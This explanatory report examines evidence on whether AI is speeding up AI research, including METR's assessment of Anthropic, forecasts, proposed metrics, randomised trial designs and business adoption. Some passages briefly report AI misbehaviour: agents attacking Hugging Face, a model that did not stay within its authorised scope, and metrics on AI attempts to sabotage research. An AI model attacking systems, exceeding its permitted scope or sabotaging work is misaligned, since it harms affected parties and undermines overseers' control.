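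This would be hard to observe from outside, as Anthropic's recent models show. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one each in July, August–September and September–October. Finish dates a month or two apart don't necessarily mean a new generation that often, because the runs may have overlapped and each model may have contributed little to the next.

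### Growth in the outside inputs

Even if AI contributed nothing to its own development, more chips and researchers would keep improving it. Cunningham and colleagues collected these estimates:

| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train notable models | 4–5x | Since 2010, estimated in 2024 |
| World stock of AI chips | 3.3x | Recent years |
| Staff at leading labs | 2–3x | 2023–2025 |
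| Revenue of AI companies | About 3x, with Anthropic an exception | Recent years |

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that AI computing capacity has grown 1,000x since the beginning of 2022. That is 4x or more a year, faster than the 3.3x in the table, so the two estimates may count capacity differently.

These rates are very high, but the inputs could make progress accelerate on their own only if their growth rates rose each year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and the table does not show staff growing faster either.

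Algorithms and outside inputs are also hard to separate. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues assumes that doubling efficiency raises a model's score as much as doubling training computing. But they cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, in which case the two effects could differ. They give an extreme example:

ability = (the smaller of efficiency and computing) × computing

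Suppose ability is limited by whichever is lower, computing or efficiency. If computing stands at 100 and efficiency at 50, doubling efficiency doubles ability, but doubling it again adds nothing until the lab has more computing. Real progress is less rigid than this. Still, if it works even partly this way, a lab could automate all its research and have to wait for more chips before benefiting from the results.

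### Chips, power and money

The computing used in leading training runs has grown faster than the world's stock of chips. If a leading run needs 4.5 times as much computing each year and the stock grows 3.3-fold, the run's share of the world's chips doubles roughly every two years. That share can't grow indefinitely, though labs can delay the limit by training for longer.

Anthropic lists chip production, the expansion of electricity grids and the speed of connections between chips as possible limits on progress. Local opposition to data centres is another constraint in the United States. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Economist report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion.

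A budget of $1 billion that triples every year exceeds $700 billion after six years, so even a very successful industry eventually struggles to pay for exponential growth. Labs still get most of their money from investors rather than revenue, so their spending depends on what investors expect AI to earn. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd attributed an apparent acceleration in the industry's revenue to Anthropic. He expected the company's growth to slow towards the industry average now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

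The price of computing could also be a problem. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, summarises in his newsletter an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing could become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years, because AI systems will be able to do so much with it. A lab with a fixed budget could then buy less than a tenth as much computing. But Todd points out that prices would also rise if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. Expensive computing is therefore a poor indicator of whether progress is about to slow.

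Better models can also loosen these limits by bringing in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can combine with the research loop, so the two together could pass the threshold even if neither did alone. They expect the economic loop to be slower, since building a data centre takes longer than changing an algorithm.

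Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Twelve months is also too short to test the limits on power and finance.

### What it costs to run an agent

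Labs pay to train a model once, but they pay for inference, the computing used to run it, every time the model is used. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that much of the recent progress has come from spending more on inference for each task. If he is right, longer time horizons partly reflect bigger budgets, and this source of progress will weaken when labs can no longer increase those budgets. Epoch AI has found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen very quickly, which supports a more optimistic view.

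Both can be right. Suppose the first agent able to do a job that takes a person ten hours does it for $500, and a year later the same job costs $50. Meanwhile, a new agent can do a 40-hour job for $3,000. The ten-hour job now costs a tenth as much, but for the longest job an agent can do, the cost per hour of human work replaced has risen from $50 to $75. If a person costs $100 an hour, the agent's saving on the longest jobs has shrunk from $50 to $25 an hour, and it would disappear if the trend continued.

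Falling prices can make this kind of limit temporary. If an agent's longest jobs cost ten times as much as a person's work, and prices fall tenfold a year, the agent will match the person's cost after a year. The dispute therefore depends on how fast costs rise for the newest capabilities compared with how fast they fall for older ones. Ord's argument is strongest for jobs that only the newest models can do, and weaker for routine research work, where a lab can use a cheaper model once one is good enough.

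Spending on inference can also produce a burst of progress that a lab can't repeat. The share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. Once the share is above 1%, it can't grow 100-fold again.

### Learning to do long tasks

Labs train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and is adjusted to make high scores more likely. This works best when a program can do the scoring, as it can for a proof or for code that has to pass tests. Naam expects AI to become superhuman in fields where programs can check the work, because machines can generate unlimited practice and check it without waiting for people or physical events.

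Models get less practice on longer tasks. In one day, an agent can make 144 attempts at a ten-minute task but only one at a 24-hour task. If the only feedback is success or failure, the model learns little from the long attempt about which of its thousands of steps went wrong. Scoring intermediate steps would help, but somebody has to decide which steps were good, and in research that may not be clear until the project ends.

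The tasks are also hard to make. METR has struggled to find enough long tasks to test leading models, and training requires many more than testing does. Somebody has to write a realistic assignment that takes days and a scoring method that an agent can't cheat. Cunningham and colleagues note that labs are only beginning to learn how to build better training environments, and that AI could help design them. Whether that is enough depends on how much training on short tasks improves a model's performance on long ones.

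Patel is more optimistic. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion), he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models suddenly became very good, since both reward persistence and contain many overlooked gains. The comparison suits work such as making a program run faster, but it is less convincing for ideas that a lab can test only with a large training run, because a failed run can tie up thousands of chips for weeks, while a failed proof uses little compute.

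### The pauses of 2026

Labs also paused some training on purpose in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments.

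The Associated Press reported that OpenAI halted training of its latest models in September after further incidents. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

A short pause has a small direct effect. If an ability doubles every four months, a two-week pause leaves it about 8% lower on any later date than it would otherwise have been. The loss is smaller if researchers use the time to prepare experiments.

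A lab that delays a release, by contrast, can keep using the model internally. Public benchmark scores then understate how capable the lab's models are and how fast its research is moving. In either case, a flatter trend in public scores after the summer of 2026 would be weak evidence that technical progress had slowed.

A longer, coordinated pause could matter much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. According to Clark, about 1,337 people, including senior staff at the major Western labs, have since signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress. METR's assessment covered the weeks around Amodei's call, and at the end of that period Anthropic was still moving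 at about twice its earlier speed.

### The case for further acceleration

Anthropic expects its gains to compound even if people still have to set research directions. It also sees no sign so far that progress in the abilities it measures is slowing. If that trend continues, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks.

The argument depends on the assumption that faster execution will keep producing more progress despite limited computing power. This assumption is more plausible for debugging and optimisation than for large experiments.

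Several forecasters concluded from METR's report that acceleration would continue. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously expected the superhuman researcher around 2030.

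The group calculates that AI was speeding up progress as much in October 2026 as its scenario had predicted for five months later. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the new forecast, so the forecast depends heavily on METR's twofold estimate and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecast also depends on AI acquiring good research taste, or making up for the lack of it, within about a year.

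Cotra goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the strength of the feedback loop. A loop with a constant strength of 0.44 would give Anthropic its 1.8x acceleration and then no more, while one with a strength above 1 would keep speeding up. The published data can't distinguish between the two.

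One reason to take these forecasts seriously is that recent errors have been underestimates. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. But people who underestimated progress can overcorrect, and Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

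### The case for steady growth or a slowdown

Naam expects very rapid progress, including AI that improves itself with growing autonomy, but no runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough. He argues that as research gets harder, each increase in ability will produce a smaller speed-up, and faster progress will require exponentially more computing and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from research spending. According to Noahpinion, they found that AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

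Naam also points to how often agents fail. On OpenAI's research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. At that rate, an agent would complete a chain of 20 such tasks without failing only about 5% of the time. This is a strong argument against expecting AI to do research without people soon, but a weaker one against acceleration, because a researcher can correct a failed step quickly, and METR found that Anthropic's gains came mainly from people working with AI assistants.

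In September, Naam also said there was no sign of progress accelerating. METR's November estimate of 1.9x at Anthropic is evidence against that, but the wider industry's result is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4x when it included models from all developers, and that it ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x with other methods. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

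Naam's conclusion depends most on the loop staying roughly as strong as it was. He would be wrong if labs shifted much more of their spending to AI researchers and those researchers remained as useful at a larger scale. Ord's case depends on inference costs rising faster than better chips and algorithms can cut them. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work, he said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

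The forecasts also concern different events:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% for the same event in 2027 | None stated for the 2027 figure |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | AI can do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks | The trend in task length holds |
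| Clark, May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of AI that could build its own successor | None given with the forecast |
| Ord, 2026 | Appreciable slowing from 2027 | Budgets can't keep pace with rising inference costs |

Anthropic expects AI to be able to do week-long tasks in 2027, and Ord predicts that progress will slow. Both could be right, because time horizons can keep growing without doubling faster. But if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027 and sharply sped up progress across the field, Ord's forecast would be wrong, and Naam's estimate of the loop would probably be too low.

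## How outsiders could check a lab's claim

The forecasts of faster progress rely heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it. They know even less about the multipliers that labs publish. But a small experiment could test a large multiplier. If AI doubles the speed of work, an experiment with about 100 tasks would probably detect it, provided a lab let someone run it. No existing law or commitment clearly obliges a lab to allow one.

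### What an outsider can't see

In July, METR (2026) used public figures to estimate how much more Anthropic's researchers get done if they produce eight times as much code. Its simplest formula raises the increase in code to the power of the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding, the gain is 8^0.5, or 2.8x. More flexible formulas gave results from 2.3x to 2.9x.

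Those results are close together because they share the same assumptions. If coding took only a quarter of researchers' time, the gain falls to 1.7x. If half of the new lines are padding, useful code increased only 4x, and the gain is 2x with the original time share or 1.4x with the lower one. METR notes that Anthropic's internal data could at least partly settle how new code compares with old. An outsider with the raw logs could randomly sample code changes from each period and have programmers judge how much each change accomplished.

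An outsider also needs to know what the lab counted. After Anthropic's leaders said that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share of merged lines closer to 50%. It is also unclear what the 45x figure in Anthropic's prospectus counts, because the prospectus doesn't define a contribution.

Even with clear definitions and complete logs, an outsider wouldn't know what the staff would have produced without AI. Hardly anyone at a leading lab still works without it, and the number of staff, their projects and their computing power have all changed since 2024. An outsider would need monthly records of all three to estimate their effects on output, and even then couldn't be sure of separating those effects from AI's.

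Outsiders also can't always test the model themselves. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. They expect that companies may become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since those models would also help competitors.

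### Reasons to overstate and understate

Anthropic sells the coding agent its engineers use, so a high figure also advertises the product, a point Infobae attributes to AI News Today. The figures also help sell shares. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its internal use of Claude is "continuously accelerating our pace of development", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

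But if AI has doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic meets a threshold in its own safety policy. Chan and colleagues add that companies could understate automation because they fear government intervention.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much wording can affect readers' understanding of an estimate. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. The private version described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

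The public statement agreed with the private central estimate, so this isn't evidence that Anthropic lied. But readers who saw only "not yet" couldn't know how close the company thought it was. A lab can also satisfy both incentives with true statements, by giving investors a large multiplier for code and safety reviewers a much smaller one for research.

### Metrics a lab could report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and what follows from it. Eleven bear on how much work AI does or how well people supervise it:

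| Metric | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Which parts of the work models might be able to do | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects, and models may have seen the answers |
| People, AI, and both together on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the result | The gap depends on the tasks and on how expert the people are |
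| Computing needed to reach a fixed score | How fast efficiency is improving | It doesn't show whether AI caused the improvement |
| Staff surveys | Where employees find AI useful | People misjudge their gains and may forget tasks they no longer do |
| AI's role in major decisions | Whether AI influences research priorities or training runs | Staff may understate its role, and the decisions may be poor |
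| How researchers spend their time | Whether they have moved from doing research to directing AI | Company priorities also change, and software can't record thinking |
| Defects in AI-written work | Whether review is keeping up | Some defects stay hidden, and companies define them differently |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether a lab needs fewer people | Hiring also depends on funding, and AI can make researchers more valuable |
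| Computing power by use | Whether internal agents use a growing share | More efficient models can do more work with a smaller share |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from people to machines | Chip prices and larger training runs also change it |
| What AI may do without approval | How much independence agents officially have | Staff may grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them |

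The remaining metrics concern misbehaviour, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage real research.

One metric can help interpret another. Suppose a lab spends $300 million a year on research staff and $600 million on computing, so computing is 67% of the total. If computing prices rise by half, that share rises to 75% even though nobody works differently. A breakdown of computing by use would show that agents hadn't taken over more of the work. Comparing agents' internal computing use with customers' use also helps distinguish automation from company growth.

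But a lab could report nearly all of these numbers without revealing its uplift. As Chan and colleagues point out, if one human task still limits overall progress, the metrics would show extensive automation and little acceleration. If AI later took over that task, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

Some of the most useful data is the hardest for labs to publish. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys as low in commercial sensitivity, but a breakdown of a lab's computing as high, because it reveals the lab's resources and research productivity. They suggest that governments collect the highly sensitive data confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. They rate controlled comparisons of people and AI as low to moderate in sensitivity, which is a strong reason to favour these comparisons.

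### Reports to regulators

Delaney and colleagues include several of these metrics in a proposed standard for reports on the risks of internal AI use. They also suggest reporting the fraction of software tasks in the company's codebase that a model can solve. This would avoid the artificial tasks in public benchmarks, but a lab could raise the figure by counting many small tasks or by counting tasks as solved when an engineer had helped.

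Another proposed figure compares how much computing is used for experiments designed by AI and for those designed by people. It would show whether agents get to use scarce resources. It could mislead if a person had the idea and an agent filled in the details, or if one huge experiment dominated the total. Comparing spending on AI researchers with human salaries has a different weakness, because the result depends on whether the lab values its AI use at cost or at the price customers pay.

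Delaney and colleagues call for attention to how a survey is worded, how its respondents are chosen and how long they spend on each answer. They also distinguish finishing one task sooner from running more tasks at once. For example, an engineer who runs five agents, each taking as long as she would, may produce five times as much, but she won't finish a project sooner if each step depends on the one before.

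A lab would send regulators an updated report every quarter, or within 14 days if new evidence undermined its previous safety argument. Each report would include the strongest arguments against its conclusions and explain any omitted evidence. The public would get a redacted summary. These rules would make selective reporting harder, but the lab would still produce the numbers.

### A randomised test inside a lab

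A credible test could follow METR's trials, in which developers listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take, and the tasks were then randomly assigned. An outside body would randomly assign each task to the newest model or an older one, and researchers would also write down beforehand what counts as finished. Staff would have less reason to withhold tasks than METR's developers did, because they would get a capable model either way.

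Randomising whole teams is better than randomising individual tasks when a model's effects spread from one task to another. For instance, an engineer might use the newest model to build a debugging tool that her colleagues then use on tasks assigned to the older model. Both sets of tasks would speed up, and the measured difference would shrink.

The lab and the outside body should agree on which outcomes to measure before seeing any results. If a lab checks ten independent outcomes and AI affects none of them, it still has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. A good main outcome would be the hours of active human work needed to reach an accepted result, with elapsed time and the cost of running the agents reported alongside it.

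Reviewers should judge quality without knowing which model produced the work, because a lab's employees may favour the model they have just built. Reviewers may still recognise a model's style, so the outside body can ask them to guess the model and check how often they are right.

The outside body should also hold the assignment list and receive the raw data directly, and the lab should agree beforehand that the body can publish the main result, whatever it is. A lab would find this easier to accept than publishing the evidence METR used. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defends the company's redactions by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap". Publishing a time ratio for a fixed set of tasks would reveal much less about how to train a model.

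Like METR's pilot, this comparison of two models wouldn't measure the gain over working without AI. If people finish twice as fast with the newest model as with the older one, the total gain could be 2.4x or 6x, depending on whether the older model makes them 1.2x or 3x as fast as they are without AI. Finding the total requires a third group that works on the same kinds of tasks without AI.

The group working without AI can be small when the claimed gain is large, and nobody in it has to spend weeks finishing a task. Suppose the typical task takes two hours with AI and the lab claims a 12x gain. The experimenters could stop every task in the no-AI group after eight hours. If more than half were finished to the same standard by then, the gain on a typical task would be below 4x.

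### How many tasks the test needs

Task times vary by large factors, so it is easier to work with their logarithms. Suppose the natural logarithm of task time has a standard deviation of 1.2. If a typical task takes two hours, about two thirds of tasks would then take between 36 minutes and 6.6 hours. The number of tasks needed in each group is:

tasks per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² ÷ (ln gain)²

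The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the model has no effect, there is a 5% chance that the trial will show one anyway. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the gain if it is real.

| True gain | Tasks per group |
|---|---|
| 4x | 12 |
| 2x | 47 |
| 1.5x | 137 |
| 1.2x | 680 |

Claims of large gains are therefore cheap to test. If tasks average four hours with the slower option and two with the faster one, testing a 2x gain takes 282 hours of work. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial, that costs about $42,000. Testing a 1.2x gain would take roughly 5,000 hours and cost about $750,000. Lab researchers are paid more than $150 an hour, but either test would be a small expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

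Detecting a gain takes fewer tasks than measuring it precisely. With 47 tasks per group, a measured gain of 2x would have a 95% interval of about 1.2x to 3.2x. Narrowing the interval to a factor of 1.2 either way would take about 330 tasks per group. Adjusting for forecasts of task times made before the assignment cuts the required number of tasks by 36% if the forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with actual times on the logarithmic scale.

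The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, which they wouldn't be if the lab randomised whole teams. Suppose each team does 20 tasks and differences between teams account for 10% of the variation in the logarithm of task time. The number of tasks required then rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. Detecting a 2x gain would take about 136 tasks per group, or seven teams on each side. The lab would need a few more teams to allow for the added uncertainty of having so few.

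### Staggered releases and outages

A lab could easily get similar evidence when it introduces a new model internally. It could give the model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others, and compare the two groups until everyone has it. If the most enthusiastic teams went first instead, the comparison would have the same weakness as Anthropic's study of employees who chose when to adopt agents. A few weeks may also be too short for people to learn what the new model can do.

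A service outage briefly shows how much staff get done without AI. It is most informative when its timing is unrelated to the workload and staff can't switch to another model. But staff may postpone work that suits AI until service returns. Suppose a team normally merges 40 changes in four hours but only eight during a four-hour outage, which suggests a gain of 5x. If it merges 20 extra changes over the next two days, it has lost only 12 of the 40, and the gain is 40 ÷ 28, or 1.4x. Outages can therefore be a more reliable measure of how much staff depend on AI than of how productive it makes them.

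### What checking exists

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest anyone has come to an outside check. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the data it could use, which includes headcount, training computing, code counts for some research teams, spending on agents, and surveys by team. The list covers much of what outsiders lack, but it doesn't include a comparison group working without AI.

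METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it, but couldn't publish the information itself. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see the full report, which is about 100 pages long.

METR is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It takes no payment for risk assessments, though METR's *Featured Research* says AI companies have given it access and tokens. It still needs their permission to do these assessments, which could make it reluctant to offend them, but its reviews have been openly critical. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks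 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic has also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, which McCandlish describes as separate from METR's assessment. ANI reported in September that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match this. That month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. These commitments are about safety, and their published descriptions include no promise to check productivity figures.

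Securities law applies more directly to some of the figures. Anthropic is offering its shares under the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 of the act lets investors sue over a material false statement or misleading omission in a registration statement, generally without proving that the company intended to deceive them. This gives Anthropic a reason to be careful with the 45x figure. But investors can sue only after the sale, and they can misunderstand what a count of code means even if it's accurate. Statements that begin "we believe", such as the one about accelerating development, are harder to challenge. In a 2015 case involving Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

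AI safety laws cover developers' internal use of their models, but not productivity as such. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models. WXXI News reports that the New York law takes effect in January 2027. Both laws set a schedule for risk reports, but Delaney and colleagues explain that companies decide most of what goes in them. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for signatories to describe how they use a model to develop other models, and lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. A company could comply by describing what its agents do, without measuring how much faster they make its researchers.

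## How much existing AI would remain unused if progress stopped

Even if an outside test confirmed a lab's multiplier, the result would describe people who get the newest models first and have strong reasons to learn to use them. Most companies are far behind. In autumn 2026, about a quarter of US businesses reported using AI in the previous two weeks. In a survey of executives published in March 2026, nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms. If models stopped improving today, their use would probably still grow for years. The benefit from that growth is much harder to estimate, because today's models are too unreliable or too expensive for some of the work they appear able to do.

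### The case in which models stop improving

Anthropic describes three possible futures in *When AI builds itself*. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because of diminishing returns or a shortage of chips, while existing models spread through the economy. Anthropic includes this case for completeness but thinks it unlikely, since none of the abilities it measures has started to level off. It would still expect major changes if progress did stall.

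Its best example is Project Glasswing, in which Claude Mythos Preview searched important software for security flaws. In the first weeks the model found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, and fixing them became the bottleneck. Each report of an unfixed flaw is useful output that nobody has acted on yet, and people could keep working through these reports even if no better model ever appeared.

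Anthropic also writes that a 100-person company can increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one. That would be a tenfold gain per employee, well above the 4x that Anthropic's research staff estimated in March 2026. Anthropic gives no measurements from ordinary businesses to support the claim.

If models stopped getting more capable, engineers could still make them cheaper to run and write better software to connect them to a company's records. Adoption might also speed up. Suppose a bank needs nine months to approve a new model. Today a better one will probably be out before the bank finishes, so it has to start again or use an old model. If models stopped changing, the bank would need to go through approval only once. But some companies buy AI now because they expect it to improve, and they would have less reason to continue.

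### What a company has to change first

Suppose an insurer wants an agent to settle small claims. A model can read a claim, compare it with the policy and draft a decision. But the policies, damage photos and payment records may be in three systems that can't exchange data. Somebody has to connect them, correct records that contradict each other, and keep the agent from opening medical files it doesn't need.

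The insurer also remains responsible if the agent wrongly refuses a claim. Its lawyers will want to know who approved the decision and how the customer can appeal. So the insurer needs people to check the agent's work, much as software teams need reviewers for AI-written code.

Suppose the insurer gets 1,000 claims a day. A clerk takes 15 minutes to settle one by hand and 5 minutes to check the agent's decision. Checking every claim takes 83 hours a day instead of 250, a gain of 3x. If the clerks check only one claim in five, they need 17 hours and the gain is 15x. But if the agent gets 2% of claims wrong, about 16 wrong decisions a day go out unchecked. To find out which claims can safely skip the check, the insurer needs a long record of the agent's errors, which it can't buy along with the model.

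Staff also have to learn when to trust the agent. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that people in controlled studies often receive training and an instruction to use the tool. Many employees get neither, so a gain in an experiment may not appear in the wider economy.

Finally, managers have to redesign the work. If every claim still waits two days for a signature, drafting the decision in seconds barely helps the customer. An MIT Sloan article quotes the researcher Kristina McElheran as saying that few people start with a blank slate and redesign what they do each Monday morning.

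### From access to measurable benefit

Estimates of AI adoption range from under 20% to nearly 90%, mostly because they measure different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three US surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks. In a survey of individuals, 41% of workers said they used generative AI at work. A survey of business executives implied that 78% of workers were at firms that had adopted AI, which Allen treats as an upper bound on access.

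Company size explains some of the difference. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers. If only these firms used AI, less than 1% of firms would have adopted it, but more than half of workers would be at a firm that had.

But firm size can't explain most of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that weighting firms by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to only 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap to 78%. The rest probably reflects differences in what people count as use and who answers the survey. About a tenth of Census respondents didn't know whether their firm used AI, and Allen suggests that senior executives may feel pressure to say theirs does.

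Bonney and colleagues also find that 57% of firms that use AI do so in only three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The other 43%, which use it in more than three, make up about 8% of all firms. Only about 10% of businesses responded to the survey, but that still yielded about 117,000 responses.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and Bloom, 2026) found that nine in ten executives reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

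| Stage | What the survey counted | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | US workers at firms that have adopted AI | 78% | November 2025 |
| Any use | US workers who use generative AI at work | 41% | November 2025 |
| Any use | US firms that used AI in the previous two weeks | 25% | October 2026 |
| Regular use | US workers who used generative AI daily in the previous week | 12% | November 2025 |
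| Deep use | US firms that use AI in at least four business functions | About 8% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Measurable benefit | Executives who report an effect on employment or productivity | About 10% | Published March 2026 |

The rows describe different groups, so we can't divide one by another to find how many users benefit. Still, most workers already have some access to AI at work, but far fewer use it every day. If models stopped improving, much of the remaining growth would have to come from people who could already use AI but rarely do.

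Surveys of small businesses give much higher figures. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs business programme use AI. These graduates are a selected group, and only 18% of those who use AI have fully integrated it into their core operations. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 88% of small businesses have tried AI and 44% use it frequently. In the same survey, 44% also call its financial effect positive, while 27% see no effect so far.

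These answers may be consistent with the executives'. An owner who saves $200 a month on bookkeeping can truthfully report a positive effect, even if it is too small to noticeably change the firm's productivity.

### Tasks that AI could speed up and tasks where people use it

Anthropic has compared two estimates of how much of each occupation AI could affect. For computing and mathematics, the estimates are 94% and 33%. They measure different things, so the 61-point gap can't be read as unused ability.

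The 94% figure comes from ratings that Eloundou and three co-authors published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would also need other software to do so, and 0 otherwise. So the 94% describes work that AI could speed up, which is a lower standard than doing the work without human help.

For its second estimate, called observed exposure, Anthropic counts a feasible task only if Claude's traffic shows that enough people use Claude for it at work. A task counts fully if Claude does it automatically and counts half if a person works alongside Claude. Anthropic then averages across tasks, weighting each by the time workers spend on it.

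The half weight alone could account for much of the gap. If people used Claude for every feasible task in computing and mathematics, but always worked alongside it, observed exposure would be only 47%. The estimate also leaves out work people do with other companies' models. But it can overstate use too, because a task counts once it appears often enough in the traffic, even if most people in the occupation still do it without AI.

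Part of the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for is real, and some of that part exists because companies have sensibly chosen not to use AI. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand, or 10 minutes if AI does it and a person checks the result. Using AI saves 20 minutes. But if one result in 50 contains an error that the checker misses, and each of these errors takes 20 hours to fix, fixing them adds an average of 24 minutes per task. The company is better off without AI, even though the task would count as one that AI can do at least twice as fast.

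Anthropic gives the example of approving prescription refills. This is fully feasible for a language model according to the 2023 ratings, but Anthropic has not observed Claude doing it. A pharmacy's software may not allow it, the law may require a person to approve each refill, or a doctor may reasonably not want to risk it.

If progress stopped, part of the gap would still close as companies gradually connected their software, and lawmakers might also change some rules. Tasks where the model makes too many costly errors would mostly remain unused unless checking became cheaper. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the gap comes from each kind of cause, so we can't use the 61 points to work out how much existing AI would remain unused.

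Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their activity. On average, these users thought AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggests, but less than the 2023 ratings imply. They use Claude unusually often, and about 30% work in computing or mathematics. Asked what AI would never be able to do, they most often mentioned work that needs judgement and knowledge of the situation. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, says in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, that the US government's list of occupations includes none in which Claude handles every task.

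### A projection and its limits

New technologies often spread along a logistic curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off when few non-users remain. On such a curve, the odds of use (users divided by non-users) multiply by the same factor every year.

The Census series rose from about 18% of businesses in mid-December 2025 to about 22% in early August 2026. The odds therefore went from 0.22 to 0.28 in eight months, which is growth of about 46% a year. The time to any later level is:

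years = ln(target odds ÷ current odds) ÷ ln(1.46)

Use of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and use of 80% to odds of 4. Counting from August 2026, use would reach 50% in about 3.4 years and 80% in about 7 years.

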